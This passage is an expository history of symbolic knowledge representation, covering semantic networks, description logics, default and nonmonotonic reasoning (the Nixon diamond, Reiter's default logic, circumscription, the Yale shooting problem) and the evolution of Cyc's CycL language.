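Others were already working on similar solutions. Hendrix (1975), in *Expanding the Utility of Semantic Networks Through Partitioning*, divided a network's nodes and links into regions called spaces. A space marks the scope of a quantified variable, the part of the statement that the quantifier governs. In the Swedish example, the node for the mother would go inside the space that "every Swede" governs, and the node for the king would go outside it. Hendrix also used spaces to separate imaginary situations from real ones and to represent the alternative worlds that a program considers when planning.

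Schubert (1976), in *Extending the Expressive Power of Semantic Networks*, kept a single network but changed how it was drawn. A solid circle stands for "some" thing, a broken circle stands for "every" thing, and a dotted arrow runs from an "every" circle to each "some" circle that depends on it. The drawings of "All dogs chase some cat" and "There is a cat which all dogs chase" differ by only one dotted arrow. An earlier network by John Anderson and Gordon Bower could represent the second sentence only by rewording it to say that there is a cat "distinguished by" the fact that all dogs chase it.

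The dotted arrows are enough as long as all the quantifiers are at the front of the formula. Schubert gave an example that is hard to write this way, "Mary will receive a scholarship provided that she passes all of the exams". Its natural form has two quantifiers, one for the scholarship inside the first half and one for the exams inside the second. Moving them to the front produces a formula with four quantifiers, which Schubert called incomprehensible when put into English. He therefore let dotted arrows also start from logical connectives, such as the one for "if and only if", to show that a quantifier belongs inside one part of a statement.

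A network that contains compound statements also needs a way to show which parts are meant to be taken as true. "John, Jim or Joe loves Mary" includes "John loves Mary", which may be false. Schubert's convention was to treat as true only the propositions that nothing else in the network points to. He also didn't think that ∀ and ∃ covered the quantifiers of English, and he wanted to express "several", "many" and "most" as statements about the sizes of sets.

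Plain networks had trouble with "or" and "not" as well as with quantifiers. Weida explains that a category with two parents belongs under both, as "woman" does under "human" and "female". But "cat or dog" has no place in such a network. Under "cat" and "dog", it would contain only animals that are both, and above them, it could also contain horses. "Not a cat" has no natural place either.

Schubert supplied translations into predicate calculus, the standard logic of predicates and quantifiers, for many of his drawings, and he regarded the two forms as close relatives. Patrick Hayes went further in his 1979 paper on the logic of frames. As Weida summarizes the argument, a frame amounts to a group of logical assertions that a program stores under one name and can retrieve by that name. The translation is easy to carry out for simple cases. The frame "elephant" becomes a predicate with one place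 and its slot "colour" a predicate with two, and the filler "grey" turns into the rule

∀x (Elephant(x) → colour(x, Grey))

Default values are harder, since this rule leaves no room for a white elephant.

David Israel and Ronald Brachman, who nicknamed Hayes's side "logic imperialists", objected that a formalism is more than a language because it also includes methods of calculation and a working program. In a later paper that Weida discusses, Woods argued that concepts are more than predicates. For example, "arch" could be a predicate of three toy blocks in the right arrangement, of the arch itself, or of a scene that contains one. Woods held that the concept connects these predicates but is distinct from each of them.

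Hayes has the stronger argument about content. Logic can connect Woods's three predicates with ordinary rules, such as the rule that an arch exists wherever three blocks stand in that arrangement. The repaired networks also got their power by copying what quantifiers do. But his argument does not settle how a program should store its assertions. Weida thought that networks remained a natural and efficient way to organize them, and Schubert valued having everything about a thing gathered around one node. Cyc's designers had reached a conclusion similar to Hayes's about content by the late 1980s, when they replaced their original language of frames and slots with a full logic.

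### "Some" and "only"

Another line of work kept the categories and slots but gave each slot a precise meaning. It began with Brachman's system KL-ONE in the late 1970s and led to description logics. These are restricted logics of categories and relations in which a program can always decide whether one statement follows from others. They are the basis of OWL, the standard language for ontologies on the web.

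Weida shows what a slot leaves unclear. If the category "animal" has a slot "eats" with the entry "food", this can mean that every animal eats some food. It can also mean that whatever an animal eats is food. Description logic has a separate expression for each, where R is a relation and C a category:

- ∃R.C is the category of things that have at least one R in C. In OWL this is "R some C".
- ∀R.C is the category of things all of whose Rs are in C. In OWL this is "R only C".

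Written out with variables, x belongs to the first category if ∃y (R(x, y) ∧ C(y)), and to the second if ∀y (R(x, y) → C(y)). The statement about mothers becomes

Swede ⊑ ∃hasMother.Person

where ⊑ means "is a subclass of" and so provides the "every". The ∃ comes second, as it should. For the king, the writer puts a category with one named member, {CarlGustaf}, in place of Person. If nobody knows who the king is, a new name will do, which is the Skolem constant again.

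The usual description logics have no variables, which limits what they can state. For example, they cannot express "people who live in the same town as their mother", because they cannot require that the path from the person and the path from the mother end at the same town.

"Only" behaves in a way that surprises nearly everyone at first. It forbids Rs outside C but doesn't require any R to exist. A thing with no R at all therefore satisfies it, because it has nothing that could break the condition. The relation hasPet shows all the cases:

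| Pets | hasPet some Cat | hasPet only Cat |
|---|---|---|
| One cat | true | true |
| A cat and a dog | true | false |
| One dog | false | false |
| None | false | true |

Someone without pets also satisfies "hasPet only Dog". This doesn't contradict "hasPet only Cat", since both hold exactly when the person has no pets (assuming nothing is both a cat and a dog).

In 2004 Alan Rector and colleagues described the mistakes they had seen while teaching OWL to newcomers using an ontology of pizzas. People wrote "only" where they needed "some", and they did not expect a statement with "only" to be true of a pizza without toppings. They also tended to assume that a description was complete. If a margherita has some tomato and some mozzarella, most of us would call it vegetarian, but a program that reasons in OWL won't classify it that way, because nothing in the description excludes ham.

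To exclude ham, we have to add that a margherita has only toppings that are tomato or mozzarella. This is easy to get wrong because in English we would normally ask for "only tomato and mozzarella", and confusing "and" with "or" was another mistake on Rector's list. With "and", each topping would have to be both tomato and mozzarella. If the ontology states that nothing is both, only a pizza with no toppings satisfies the condition. Such a pizza is possible, so the program may not report an error. Rector and colleagues drew on their experience as teachers, so their paper doesn't establish how frequent each mistake is, but it does show that even people who had chosen to learn the language made them.

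### Relations with three or more places

A sale is one of many relations with too many participants for a single link. Woods also considered "Y is between X and Z", which some networks drew as a LOCATION link from Y to a node "between X and Z". If this node names a place, there is only one place between any two things. If it stands for a range of places, the link has to mean "is at one of these", which includes an unstated "there exists". Woods found a reading that works, in which the node stands for the predicate "lies between X and Z". He doubted that anyone would find such a natural way to divide "John sold Mary a book".

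Splitting a sale into pairs loses information. Suppose that John sells Mary a novel and Sue an atlas:

soldTo(John, Mary)

soldTo(John, Sue)

sold(John, Novel)

sold(John, Atlas)

The same four facts would be true if Mary had bought the atlas and Sue had bought the novel. Adding a pair for Mary and the novel would fix this case, but the same problem arises once the facts include prices, dates or repeated sales.

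A predicate in logic can have more than two places, so a writer can use sold(John, Mary, Novel). Schubert's networks also allowed this, with links marked A, B and C for the first, second and third places. He complained that Quillian had forced such relations into pairs by treating "to Mary" as a property of the giving. A predicate's number of places is fixed, however, so recording the price requires a predicate with four places, and recording the date as well requires one with five. These are strictly different predicates, and writers need extra rules to connect them.

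The alternative is to treat the event itself as an object:

∃e (Selling(e) ∧ seller(e, John) ∧ buyer(e, Mary) ∧ goods(e, Novel))

In 1967 the philosopher Donald Davidson proposed this form for sentences about actions, and the node that Woods used for a sale is the same idea in a network. No relation now has more than two places. A writer can add a price or a date without changing anything else. Leaving out a part gives a statement that follows from the whole, so a program can go from "John sold Mary a novel on Tuesday" to "John sold a novel" without a special rule. In *Discourse and Inference*, Hobbs (2003) makes this a general policy, which he calls "ontological promiscuity". He admits many more kinds of things into the ontology so that the logic can stay simple.

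Schubert found the notion of a specific action a little obscure, and he doubted that labels such as "agent" and "object" name basic relations, because their meaning shifts with the verb. The object is a physical thing when someone hands over a parcel but a proposition when someone passes on news. He took the labels as reminders for the reader and expected a deeper analysis to break "John handed the book to Mary" into successive states: John wants Mary to have the book, then it moves towards her in his hand, and then it is near her. His doubts about the labels are a good reason to write rules about what a seller or a buyer is, since a program can't get this from the labels alone. These doubts don't affect the logical advantages of having the event as an object.

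Lenat and Marcus use the device for "A person sees their daughter take her first step." Their formula has variables for the person, the daughter and the event e in which the daughter walks. Because the formula treats the event as an object, the person can see it, and it can come before or after other events. "First" can then be expressed without its own predicate, as the condition that no event f in which the daughter walks starts before e.

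Denying that something happened also requires a condition of this kind. A node for the sale can't represent "John did not sell Mary a novel", because the node would record that the sale happened. The statement has to cover all events: for every event e, either e is not a sale, its seller is not John, its buyer is not Mary, or the goods are not a novel.

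## Rules with exceptions: inheritance and default logic

Even a logic with quantifiers has no good way to state that birds fly. The obvious formula is false, and it does damage as soon as the knowledge base contains a penguin:

∀x (Bird(x) → Flies(x))

∀x (Penguin(x) → Bird(x))

∀x (Penguin(x) → ¬Flies(x))

Penguin(Tweety)

The first two rules imply that Tweety flies, and the third implies that she doesn't. In ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so a program could also derive that barns have heads.

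We could try writing the exceptions into the rule:

∀x (Bird(x) ∧ ¬Penguin(x) ∧ ¬Ostrich(x) ∧ … → Flies(x))

In *On Reasoning by Default*, the computer scientist Raymond Reiter explained why this fails. Suppose all we know about Tweety is that she is a bird. To conclude that she flies, a program must first prove that she isn't a penguin or an ostrich. It has no information about either, so it can't apply the rule, even though Tweety is the kind of bird the rule should cover. The list of exceptions also has no natural end. *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning* (Reiter and Criscuolo, 1980) mentions dead birds and birds covered in oil.

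Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird assumes that she flies, but drops that assumption after learning that she is a penguin. Ordinary logic doesn't allow this, because whatever follows from a set of statements still follows when more statements are added. Reasoning in which new information can remove an earlier conclusion is called nonmonotonic. Network builders and logicians each looked for a way to do this kind of reasoning.

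### Cancelling in networks

In a network, a class's properties pass down to everything below it, a process called inheritance. The simplest way to allow exceptions is to let a lower link cancel a higher one. Morgenstern (1999), in *Inheritance*, gives an example in which one link runs from "mammal" to "placental animal" and another from "marsupial" to "mammal". A cancel link, which reads "is not a", runs from "marsupial" to "placental animal". A program checking whether a kangaroo is a placental animal climbs to "marsupial", finds the cancel link there and ignores the link higher up. Exceptions can have exceptions too. Most animals don't fly, but birds do, except for some such as penguins.

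If a lower link can cancel the one from "mammal" to "placental animal", the higher link is only a default and no longer means that every mammal is a placental animal. In the simplest networks that allow cancelling, every link is a default, even the one from "marsupial" to "mammal".

The program also needs a way to choose between links that disagree. Early systems let the nearest link win. Suppose that elephants are grey, royal elephants are not, and Clyde is a royal elephant:

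Clyde → royal elephant → elephant → grey

royal elephant — not → grey

The path from Clyde to "not grey" has two links and the path to "grey" has three, so the program concludes that Clyde isn't grey. This method works in a plain tree because the nearer class is always the more specific one.

Now somebody adds a direct link from Clyde to "elephant". The link is true but redundant, since it follows from the existing links. It creates a second two-link path, from Clyde through "elephant" to "grey", so the program has a tie. If there is another class between Clyde and "royal elephant", such as "baby royal elephant", the wrong path is shorter. Touretzky, Horty and Thomason, in *A Clash of Intuitions* (1987), name two well-known systems, FRL and NETL, whose inheritance was unsound for reasons like this.

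David Touretzky had published a fix in a 1986 book, *The Mathematics of Inheritance Systems*. Instead of counting links, he used what he called inferential distance. One class is nearer to Clyde than another if a path leads from Clyde through the first class to the second, however long that path is. "Royal elephant" is nearer than "elephant" because a path leads from Clyde through "royal elephant" to "elephant", and adding redundant links doesn't change that.

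Morgenstern states the condition more formally. Suppose a path leads from x to a class u and then by a single link to a property y. The path is overridden if some class v lies on a path from x to u and has a direct link of the opposite kind to y. In the example, x is Clyde, u is "elephant", v is "royal elephant" and y is "grey".

### The Nixon diamond

Quakers are typically pacifists, and Republicans typically are not. Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Drawn as a network, these facts form a diamond with Nixon at the bottom and "pacifist" at the top. No path leads from Nixon through "Quaker" to "Republican", or through "Republican" to "Quaker", so neither class is nearer to him and inferential distance does not resolve the conflict.

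A cautious, or "sceptical", program concludes nothing about whether Nixon is a pacifist. A bold, or "credulous", program draws as many conclusions as it can. To avoid a contradiction, it has to keep two separate sets of conclusions, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he isn't.

A program that follows the shortest path can't detect the problem. Touretzky and colleagues note that it either picks an answer arbitrarily or reports both. Reiter and Criscuolo found a version in which it gives a definite but unjustified answer. Suppose the network records that Republicans are typically hawks and that no hawk is a pacifist, instead of linking "Republican" directly to "not a pacifist". The path through "Quaker" then has two links and the path through "hawk" has three. The program labels the man a pacifist only because the network's author used an extra concept on one side.

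A cautious program can also miss conclusions that hold however a conflict is resolved. In an example Morgenstern takes from Lynn Stein's work, a network contains a conflict over whether seedless grape vines are fruit plants. They are plants either way, but a cautious program that stops at the conflict may never conclude this. A program can avoid the problem by working out every bold set of conclusions and keeping those that all the sets share, though this takes more computation.

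### Can a concept survive cancelling?

Ronald Brachman's *I Lied About the Trees, Or, Defaults and Definitions in Knowledge Representation* (1985) attacked networks in which users could cancel any property of a concept. The title comes from a riddle that asks what is big and grey, has a trunk and lives in trees. The answer is an elephant, and the person asking then admits to having lied about the trees. If users can cancel every property of elephants in this way, nothing follows from the statement that Clyde is an elephant. Someone could enter a teapot as an elephant with no trunk, legs or skin, and nothing in the network would rule this out.

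Brachman was mainly concerned with descriptions that get their meaning from their parts. Anything that fits "elephant with three legs" should be an elephant and have three legs. Defaults don't guarantee this, although cancelling them seems to make such elephants easy to represent. If having three legs is itself only a default, a three-legged elephant may have four. Defaults also can't define a triangle as "a polygon with three sides", because that definition requires all triangles to have three sides and all three-sided polygons to be triangles.

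A program needs definitions to work out for itself where a new class belongs. With description logic, it can determine that "person whose children are all surgeons" is a subclass of "person whose children are all doctors", provided that surgeons are doctors. If "all doctors" describes only the typical case, this doesn't follow, and people have to place each class by hand.

Description logics have the opposite weakness. Morgenstern describes a catalogue of drugs in which cephalosporins, a family of antibiotics, are expensive, except for one generic product. Description logic cannot state this exception. The best a user can do is add a slot as a flag and switch it on for that product.

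Horty and Thomason (1988), in *Mixing Strict and Defeasible Inheritance*, accepted that defaults alone can't represent definitions and allowed both strict and default links in one network. A strict link, which allows no exceptions, can run from "triangle" to "polygon", while a default link runs from "bird" to "flier". Brachman's argument counts only against using defaults for everything, so this is a good answer to it, but someone still has to decide which links are strict. That is easy for triangles but hard for elephants, because an elephant that has lost its trunk is still an elephant.

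### Reiter's default logic

Reiter's solution was a new kind of inference rule. In the logic he published in 1980, the rule about birds is:

Bird(x) : Flies(x) / Flies(x)

It means that if x is a bird, and x flying is consistent with everything the program believes, the program may conclude that x flies. The part before the colon is the prerequisite, the part between the colon and the slash is the justification, and the last part is the conclusion. The program has to prove the prerequisite, but the justification only has to be consistent with what it believes. So the program doesn't have to prove that Tweety isn't an ostrich before concluding that Tweety flies.

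The conclusions a program reaches depend on which default rules it has already applied. In *On Reasoning by Default*, Reiter discussed a pair of rules: if you can't deduce A, infer B, and if you can't deduce B, infer A. Whichever rule the program applies first blocks the other. Reiter called this behaviour unacceptable and wanted the conclusions to be the same whatever order the rules were applied in. His 1980 logic instead allows several sets of conclusions, called extensions, and defines them without mentioning order.

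Let W be the set of hard facts, including rules without exceptions. A set E is an extension if it is the smallest set that

- contains W,
- contains everything that follows from its own members in ordinary logic, and
- contains the conclusion of each default rule whose prerequisite it contains and whose justification is consistent with E.

Because the last condition refers to the finished set E, we start by guessing E. We then build a set from W using only the default rules whose justifications are consistent with the guess. If the result equals the guess, it is an extension.

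Suppose W contains Bird(Tweety) and the two strict rules about penguins. We guess that E consists of W, Flies(Tweety) and whatever follows from them. The justification Flies(Tweety) is consistent with E, so the default rule applies, and building from W gives E again. E is the only extension. It also contains ¬Penguin(Tweety), because penguins don't fly. If we now add Penguin(Tweety) to W, then ¬Flies(Tweety) follows from W and the default rule can't apply. The only extension is now W and its ordinary consequences.

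For Nixon, W contains Quaker(Nixon) and Republican(Nixon), and there are two default rules:

Quaker(x) : Pacifist(x) / Pacifist(x)

Republican(x) : ¬Pacifist(x) / ¬Pacifist(x)

If we guess that E contains Pacifist(Nixon), only the first rule applies, and we get the guess back. If we guess that E contains ¬Pacifist(Nixon) instead, only the second rule applies, and we again get the guess back. A guess with neither statement fails because both rules would then apply. A guess with both fails because it is inconsistent, which blocks both rules. There are therefore exactly two extensions. A bold program accepts one of them, while a cautious program accepts only the statements found in both.

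Inferential distance has no counterpart in this logic. If "penguins don't fly" is also a default, a penguin gets two extensions just as Nixon does, and in one of them it flies. Reiter and Criscuolo dealt with such cases by adding a condition to the justification:

Bird(x) : Flies(x) ∧ ¬Penguin(x) / Flies(x)

This puts an exception back into the rule, but the program still doesn't have to prove that a bird isn't a penguin.

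They also showed that chaining defaults can lead to a wrong conclusion even when no rules conflict. High school dropouts are typically adults, and adults are typically employed, but we shouldn't conclude that dropouts are typically employed, or that they are typically unemployed. The problem remains even if the first rule has no exceptions. All 21-year-olds are adults, and adults are typically married, but we shouldn't assume that a 21-year-old is married. Inferential distance doesn't help here because the only path runs from "21-year-old" through "adult" to "married", so there is no other path to override it. The author of the rule about adults has to add a condition that excludes 21-year-olds.

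Reiter's logic cannot express that a default is wrong, because his defaults are rules for drawing conclusions, not statements that can be negated. Being able to record such denials would be convenient. Miller, Perlis and Purang (1996) took up this problem in *Defaults Denied* and found that some existing formalisms could solve it, but with drawbacks.

These interactions make a large collection of defaults hard to maintain. In ordinary logic, adding a true statement to a correct description of the world leaves it correct, but a new default rule can look reasonable and still combine with old rules to produce wrong conclusions. Reiter and Criscuolo therefore proposed a program that would search for pairs of rules that might conflict and ask the rules' author what to conclude in each case.

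Their extra conditions also mean that there may be no extension, whereas there is always at least one if the justification of every default rule is the same as its conclusion. Suppose Ann comes to a party unless Bob does, Bob comes unless Carl does, and Carl comes unless Ann does. (The rule for Ann has the justification that Ann comes and Bob doesn't, and the other two rules follow the same pattern.) These rules have no extension, because both possibilities for Ann lead to a contradiction. If Ann comes, Carl stays away, so Bob comes, so Ann stays away. If Ann stays away, Carl comes, so Bob stays away, so Ann comes.

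Defaults have uses besides handling exceptions. In Reiter's example, if an airline timetable shows no direct flight from Vancouver to New York, we assume there isn't one. This is the closed world assumption. It spares the airline from listing the many pairs of cities it doesn't connect, but it is reasonable only if the timetable is complete. Defaults can also help with the frame problem, which is the difficulty of representing what stays the same when something changes. When someone paints a box blue, almost everything else stays as it was, and it would be hopeless to write a rule for each thing that painting doesn't affect. A default can address this by letting a program assume that an action leaves a fact unchanged unless the program can deduce otherwise.

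### McCarthy's circumscription

John McCarthy's alternative, circumscription, keeps the ordinary form of rules and adds a predicate Ab, for "abnormal":

∀x (Bird(x) ∧ ¬Ab(x) → Flies(x))

This formula alone allows any bird not to fly, since any bird may be abnormal. Circumscription adds the assumption that as little is abnormal as the facts permit. It starts with all the situations in which every statement in the knowledge base is true, then discards any situation if another has only some of the same abnormal things and no others. A conclusion follows if it is true in all the situations that remain.

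If the knowledge base contains just this rule and Bird(Tweety), nothing has to be abnormal, so Tweety flies. If we add that she is a penguin and that penguins don't fly, she has to be abnormal, and it no longer follows that she flies.

Anyone who uses circumscription must also choose what may vary between the situations being compared. Suppose the knowledge base has the strict rule about penguins, but its only fact about Tweety is that she is a bird. If we compare only situations with the same penguins, we can't rule out that Tweety is a penguin, so we can't conclude that she flies. If the penguins may vary, we can conclude that Tweety flies, but also that there are no penguins, because without penguins, no bird has to be abnormal.

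For Nixon we need one predicate for abnormal Quakers and another for abnormal Republicans. He is an abnormal Quaker in some of the remaining situations and an abnormal Republican in others, so circumscription gives the cautious answer that he is one or the other. Penguins lead to the same conflict if "penguins don't fly" is a default with its own abnormality predicate. Whoever writes the rules then has to add that penguins are abnormal birds, or give the penguin rule priority. In *Tractable Theories of Multiple Defeasible Inheritance in Ordinary Nonmonotonic Logics*, Haugh examined a general method that McCarthy had suggested for inheritance, found that it gave unintuitive results on networks like the Nixon diamond, and revised it substantially.

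### The Yale shooting problem

In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott of Yale University published an example in which both logics failed to give the obvious answer. Someone loads a gun, waits for a moment and then shoots at Fred, who is alive at the start. Shooting a loaded gun at Fred kills him. For everything else, there is a default that facts persist:

∀f ∀a ∀s (Holds(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, a, s) → Holds(f, result(a, s)))

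If a fact f holds in a situation s, and f isn't abnormal with respect to the action a in s, then f still holds after a. We expect Fred to die, but another history also fits the rules:

| | At the start | After loading | After waiting | After shooting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | Fred alive | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred dead |
| Unwanted | Fred alive | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun not loaded | Fred alive |

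In the expected history, the only exception to persistence is that Fred dies when the gun is fired. In the unwanted history, the only exception is that the gun becomes unloaded during the wait. With the gun empty, Fred's survival is not an exception. Neither history's set of exceptions contains the other's, so circumscription keeps both histories and can't conclude that Fred dies. Default logic likewise has an extension for each history.

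Both results follow from the definitions. People reject the unwanted history because waiting doesn't unload a gun, and minimizing exceptions doesn't capture that reason.

Yoav Shoham, Henry Kautz and Vladimir Lifschitz each proposed methods that place exceptions as late as possible. The gun then stays loaded during the wait, and Fred dies. But these methods give odd results about the past. If someone parks a car in the morning and finds it gone in the evening, the methods imply that it was stolen just before the owner returned.

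Other repairs brought in causes, so that a fact changes only if something causes it to change. The theft can then have happened at any time during the day. In 1991 Reiter showed that in many cases ordinary logic is enough, provided that the writer lists every action that can change a fact:

∀a ∀s (Loaded(result(a, s)) ↔ a = load ∨ (Loaded(s) ∧ a ≠ shoot))

The gun is loaded after an action if and only if the action was loading it, or it was already loaded and the action wasn't shooting. A loaded gun therefore stays loaded after waiting. However, the writer has to know all the relevant actions, and this formula doesn't account for someone removing the bullets.

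The later repairs solved the shooting problem by adding knowledge about actions and causes. They don't provide a general way to choose between conflicting defaults, and they don't help with the Nixon case.

### Defaults, statistics and generic sentences

A default describes what a normal member of a group is like, not just what is true of most members. Reiter and Criscuolo compare "Most birds fly" with "Most voters prefer Carter". Both report a majority, but only the first also describes what is normal. If we learn that Maureen is a voter, we shouldn't assume that she prefers Carter. As a test, they suggest replacing "most" with "typically", which sounds right in the sentence about birds but not in the one about voters.

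Doyle (1988), in *On Universal Theories of Defaults*, argued that the choice of a default should depend on its usefulness as well as its probability. Making an assumption saves the effort of finding out, but one has to weigh this against the consequences of being wrong. For example, if you need directions on an army base and can't read the insignia of rank, Doyle advises assuming that the soldier in front of you is a colonel. You will probably be wrong, but the soldier will feel flattered and be more willing to help. One could object that calling someone a colonel doesn't require believing it. Doyle's point about consequences is easier to accept when an assumption is probable but dangerous. Even if most guns that people keep at home are unloaded, nobody should handle one on that assumption.

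Generic sentences such as "birds fly" differ from both. They have no "all" or "most", and people accept some of them when the majority is on the other side:

| Sentence | True of most members? | Acceptable as a generic sentence? | Good default for one member? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds fly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ducks lay eggs | No, only adult females do | Yes | No |
| Mosquitoes carry malaria | No, very few do | Yes | Only as a precaution |
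| Books are paperbacks | Perhaps | No | For some purposes, such as estimating weight |

Not every true generic sentence works as a default rule. Given the rule "ducks lay eggs", a program would conclude that each new duck lays eggs, and would usually be wrong. Researchers have since tested language models on similar sentences.

### A clash of intuitions

By 1987 several inheritance methods handled both redundant links and the Nixon diamond properly. Touretzky and colleagues found that these methods still gave conflicting results, and that each seemed to have good intuitions behind it.

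Cautious methods differ in how far they let doubt spread. Suppose that pacifists are typically anti-military, that football fans typically are not, and that Nixon is a football fan. One cautious method leaves open whether Nixon is a pacifist, so it does not accept the path from Nixon through "pacifist" to "anti-military". Nothing then opposes the path through "football fan", and the method concludes that he is not anti-military. Another method leaves this second question open too, because Nixon might be a pacifist, in which case the two paths would conflict.

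Another disagreement concerns the direction of reasoning. In one example, a town's residents are typically both Quakers and Republicans, so it is unclear whether they are pacifists. The town's teachers are typically residents but not Republicans. On the downward view, each class inherits properties from the classes above it. Since it is unclear whether the residents are pacifists, the teachers inherit no conclusion either way. On the upward view, a program builds an argument starting from the teachers. Because they are not Republicans, only the path through "Quaker" is open, and the program concludes that they are pacifists. The upward answer seems better to me here only if we may treat the teachers as ordinary Quakers, which the network doesn't settle.

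Researchers disagreed about when one path overrides another. Suppose Clyde is both a royal elephant and an African elephant. Elephants are normally grey, but royal elephants are not. Touretzky's original method finds a conflict because "royal elephant" doesn't lie on the path from Clyde through "African elephant" to "elephant". Erik Sandewall thought Clyde was clearly not grey, because African elephants are grey only because elephants are, and the information about royal elephants is more specific.

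The result is less convincing with different labels. Suppose George is both a marine and a chaplain. Marines and chaplains are typically men, men typically drink beer, and chaplains typically don't. The diagram has the same shape, so Sandewall's rule implies that George doesn't drink beer. Touretzky and colleagues were less sure, and pointed out that the most useful missing fact is how many marines drink beer. If two networks have the same shape but need different answers, no method based only on shape can give the right answer for both. So the clash comes at least partly from information missing from the networks. Schlechta and Makinson still found problems in quite simple diagrams in *On Principles and Problems of Defeasible Inheritance* (1992).

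Doyle doubted that any single theory of defaults would settle such disagreements. He regarded default rules as preferences about what to conclude and expected them to conflict in any database that combined the knowledge of several experts. Choosing a set of conclusions then resembles a group decision, which is subject to well-known impossibility results. Some designers had already given up on a general method and let users program their own inheritance. Cyc's designers later had the program compare the arguments for and against a conclusion.

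### The cost of checking for exceptions

Reiter's rules require a consistency check, and in predicate logic no program can always carry it out. A systematic search will eventually find a contradiction if there is one, but it may never end if there isn't. Reiter and Criscuolo suggested networks as a practical shortcut. To check whether Tweety might fly, a program follows the strict links upward from Tweety. If it doesn't reach "doesn't fly" within a certain number of steps, it assumes that she flies. This assumption may sometimes be wrong, but the program never has to check penguins, ostriches and the other exceptions one by one.

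Without variables and quantifiers, the check always ends but can still take very long. In 1992 Georg Gottlob showed that deciding whether a statement belongs to at least one extension is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Roughly, the program has to search through combinations of default rules and, for each combination, solve another search problem to check whether the statements are consistent. No known method solves even the inner problem in polynomial time, that is, in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The cautious question, whether a statement belongs to every extension, is just as hard.

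Reasoning over simple networks can be much faster, depending on the method. Morgenstern reports that Stein found a polynomial-time algorithm for upward inheritance, which climbs from the starting node and removes links that more specific ones override. Bart Selman and Hector Levesque proved in 1989 that downward inheritance is NP-hard, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P equals NP.

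## How Cyc's language came to handle exceptions and contexts

In 1984 Cyc's writers worked with frames and slots, plus if-then rules like those in expert systems, and used neither Reiter's logic nor McCarthy's. By about 1990 Lenat and his colleague Ramanathan Guha had moved the project to CycL, a language built on full predicate calculus, and added ways to handle exceptions and statements that hold only in some circumstances. They made these changes because writers kept running into ordinary facts that they could not express in frames.

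### Facts that did not fit into slots

A frame for a man called Fred can have a slot for his birthplace, with "Bilbao" as the filler. But a writer may know only that Fred was born in Bilbao or Vitoria. Putting both cities in the slot would give Fred two birthplaces, and leaving it empty would mean the program couldn't even rule out Paris. Statements with "someone" are as hard to enter as statements with "or". In 1995 Lenat gave the example "Every married person married someone", where the writer has no particular spouse to put in the slot.

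Another of his examples was "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio". This fact concerns three cities, but a frame system has to store it under one of them, probably Austin. A program that looks in the frame for Dallas won't find it unless somebody has also entered it there in a different form.

Beliefs are even harder to represent in frames. In "Israel believes the U.S. wanted Arafat to receive the Nobel Peace Prize", the belief is itself a statement, and it contains another statement about Arafat. Neither can be stored as a fact in the frames for the United States or Arafat, because Israel could be mistaken. Writers also wanted to describe Cyc's own assertions, for example by recording that an expert had entered most of the rules about meningitis in 1975, but a slot can't point to a rule unless the rule has its own name.

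All of these are easy to write in CycL. In ordinary logical notation they look like this:

bornIn(Fred, Bilbao) ∨ bornIn(Fred, Vitoria)

∀x (Married(x) → ∃y married(x, y))

between(Austin, Dallas, SanAntonio)

believes(Israel, wanted(USA, receives(Arafat, NobelPeacePrize)))

The symbol ∨ means "or". The last line goes beyond the standard logic of predicates and quantifiers, in which predicates apply to things and not to statements. CycL allows it by treating a statement as a thing that other statements can be about, which is called reification.

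The old if-then rules in expert systems were instructions to add B when A turned up, so they gave a program no way to get from "not B" to "not A". With the rule "if a figure is a square, it has four sides", such a program records that each square it is given has four sides. But if it is told that a figure does not have four sides, it adds nothing, because the rule's condition isn't met. In logic, the same rule is a statement about all figures, so it also implies that a figure without four sides is not a square.

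In the new language, the frame was no longer the unit of knowledge. *The Cyc Knowledge Base*, which describes the later system, calls the contents a "sea of assertions", in which no assertion is more about one of its terms than about another. For example, the fact about Austin is now equally about Dallas.

### Why the numbers went

Some general rules, such as "birds fly", have exceptions. Cyc first handled these by giving every assertion a certainty factor, a number for how sure one could be of it. Many expert systems did the same, and the method works tolerably well when one person chooses all the numbers.

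Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 100. One writer gives a rule 95, and another writer, working on something else, gives a different rule 94. If the two rules ever lead to opposite conclusions, the first prevails, though nobody has compared them. Later a third writer adds two rules that belong between these, at 94.4 and 94.6. If the first writer then lowers 95 to 94.5, that rule drops below the one at 94.6, though nobody intended to change their order.

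Lenat described a trap that builders of expert systems knew well. They ended up hiding information in the fourth and fifth decimal places of the numbers they assigned to rules, so that one rule would barely override another. Because any two numbers can be compared, making up a number for one assertion ranks it against all the others. Cyc had dozens of people making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. The numbers also didn't measure anything, since nobody knows the probability that you can see a person's nose but not their heart, only that it is high.

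Cyc's designers therefore dropped certainty factors except where they had real statistics. Assertions became true by default, and a writer could rank two of them by adding a third, for example that the rule about seeing noses fails more often than the rule about not seeing hearts. The added assertion ranked only those two rules.

When Cyc dropped numerical certainties, it lost a way to measure how doubt accumulates over a chain of reasoning. If each step holds 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all the steps in a chain of twenty hold only about 36 per cent of the time. A system that treats each step as true by default does not track this decline. Lenat and Marcus concede that logic can lead to errors when a chain is very long and each step is only usually true. They suggest using language models as a check, since a conclusion unlike anything anyone has written deserves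 suspicion.

### Weighing arguments

In the version that Lenat and Guha published in 1990, the rule that birds fly is:

isa(x, Bird) ∧ ¬ab1(x) ⊃ flies(x)

Here isa is Cyc's instance-of relation, ⊃ is an older sign for →, and ab1 means "abnormal in the respect that matters for this rule". Other defaults use ab2, ab3 and so on. The rule has the same form as McCarthy's, but Cyc collects arguments, whereas circumscription looks for the situations with the fewest abnormal things.

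An argument for a statement is like a proof of it, except that it may assume that something is not abnormal. Each step is an assertion from the knowledge base, an assumption such as ¬ab1(Tweety), or something that follows from earlier steps by ordinary logic. Having an argument for a statement is not enough to accept it, because there may be a better argument against it. The argumentation axiom states when to accept it:

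∀p ∀a ((argumentFor(a, p) ∧ ¬invalidArg(a) ∧ ∀b (argumentFor(b, ¬p) ⊃ (invalidArg(b) ∨ preferred(a, b)))) ⊃ true(p))

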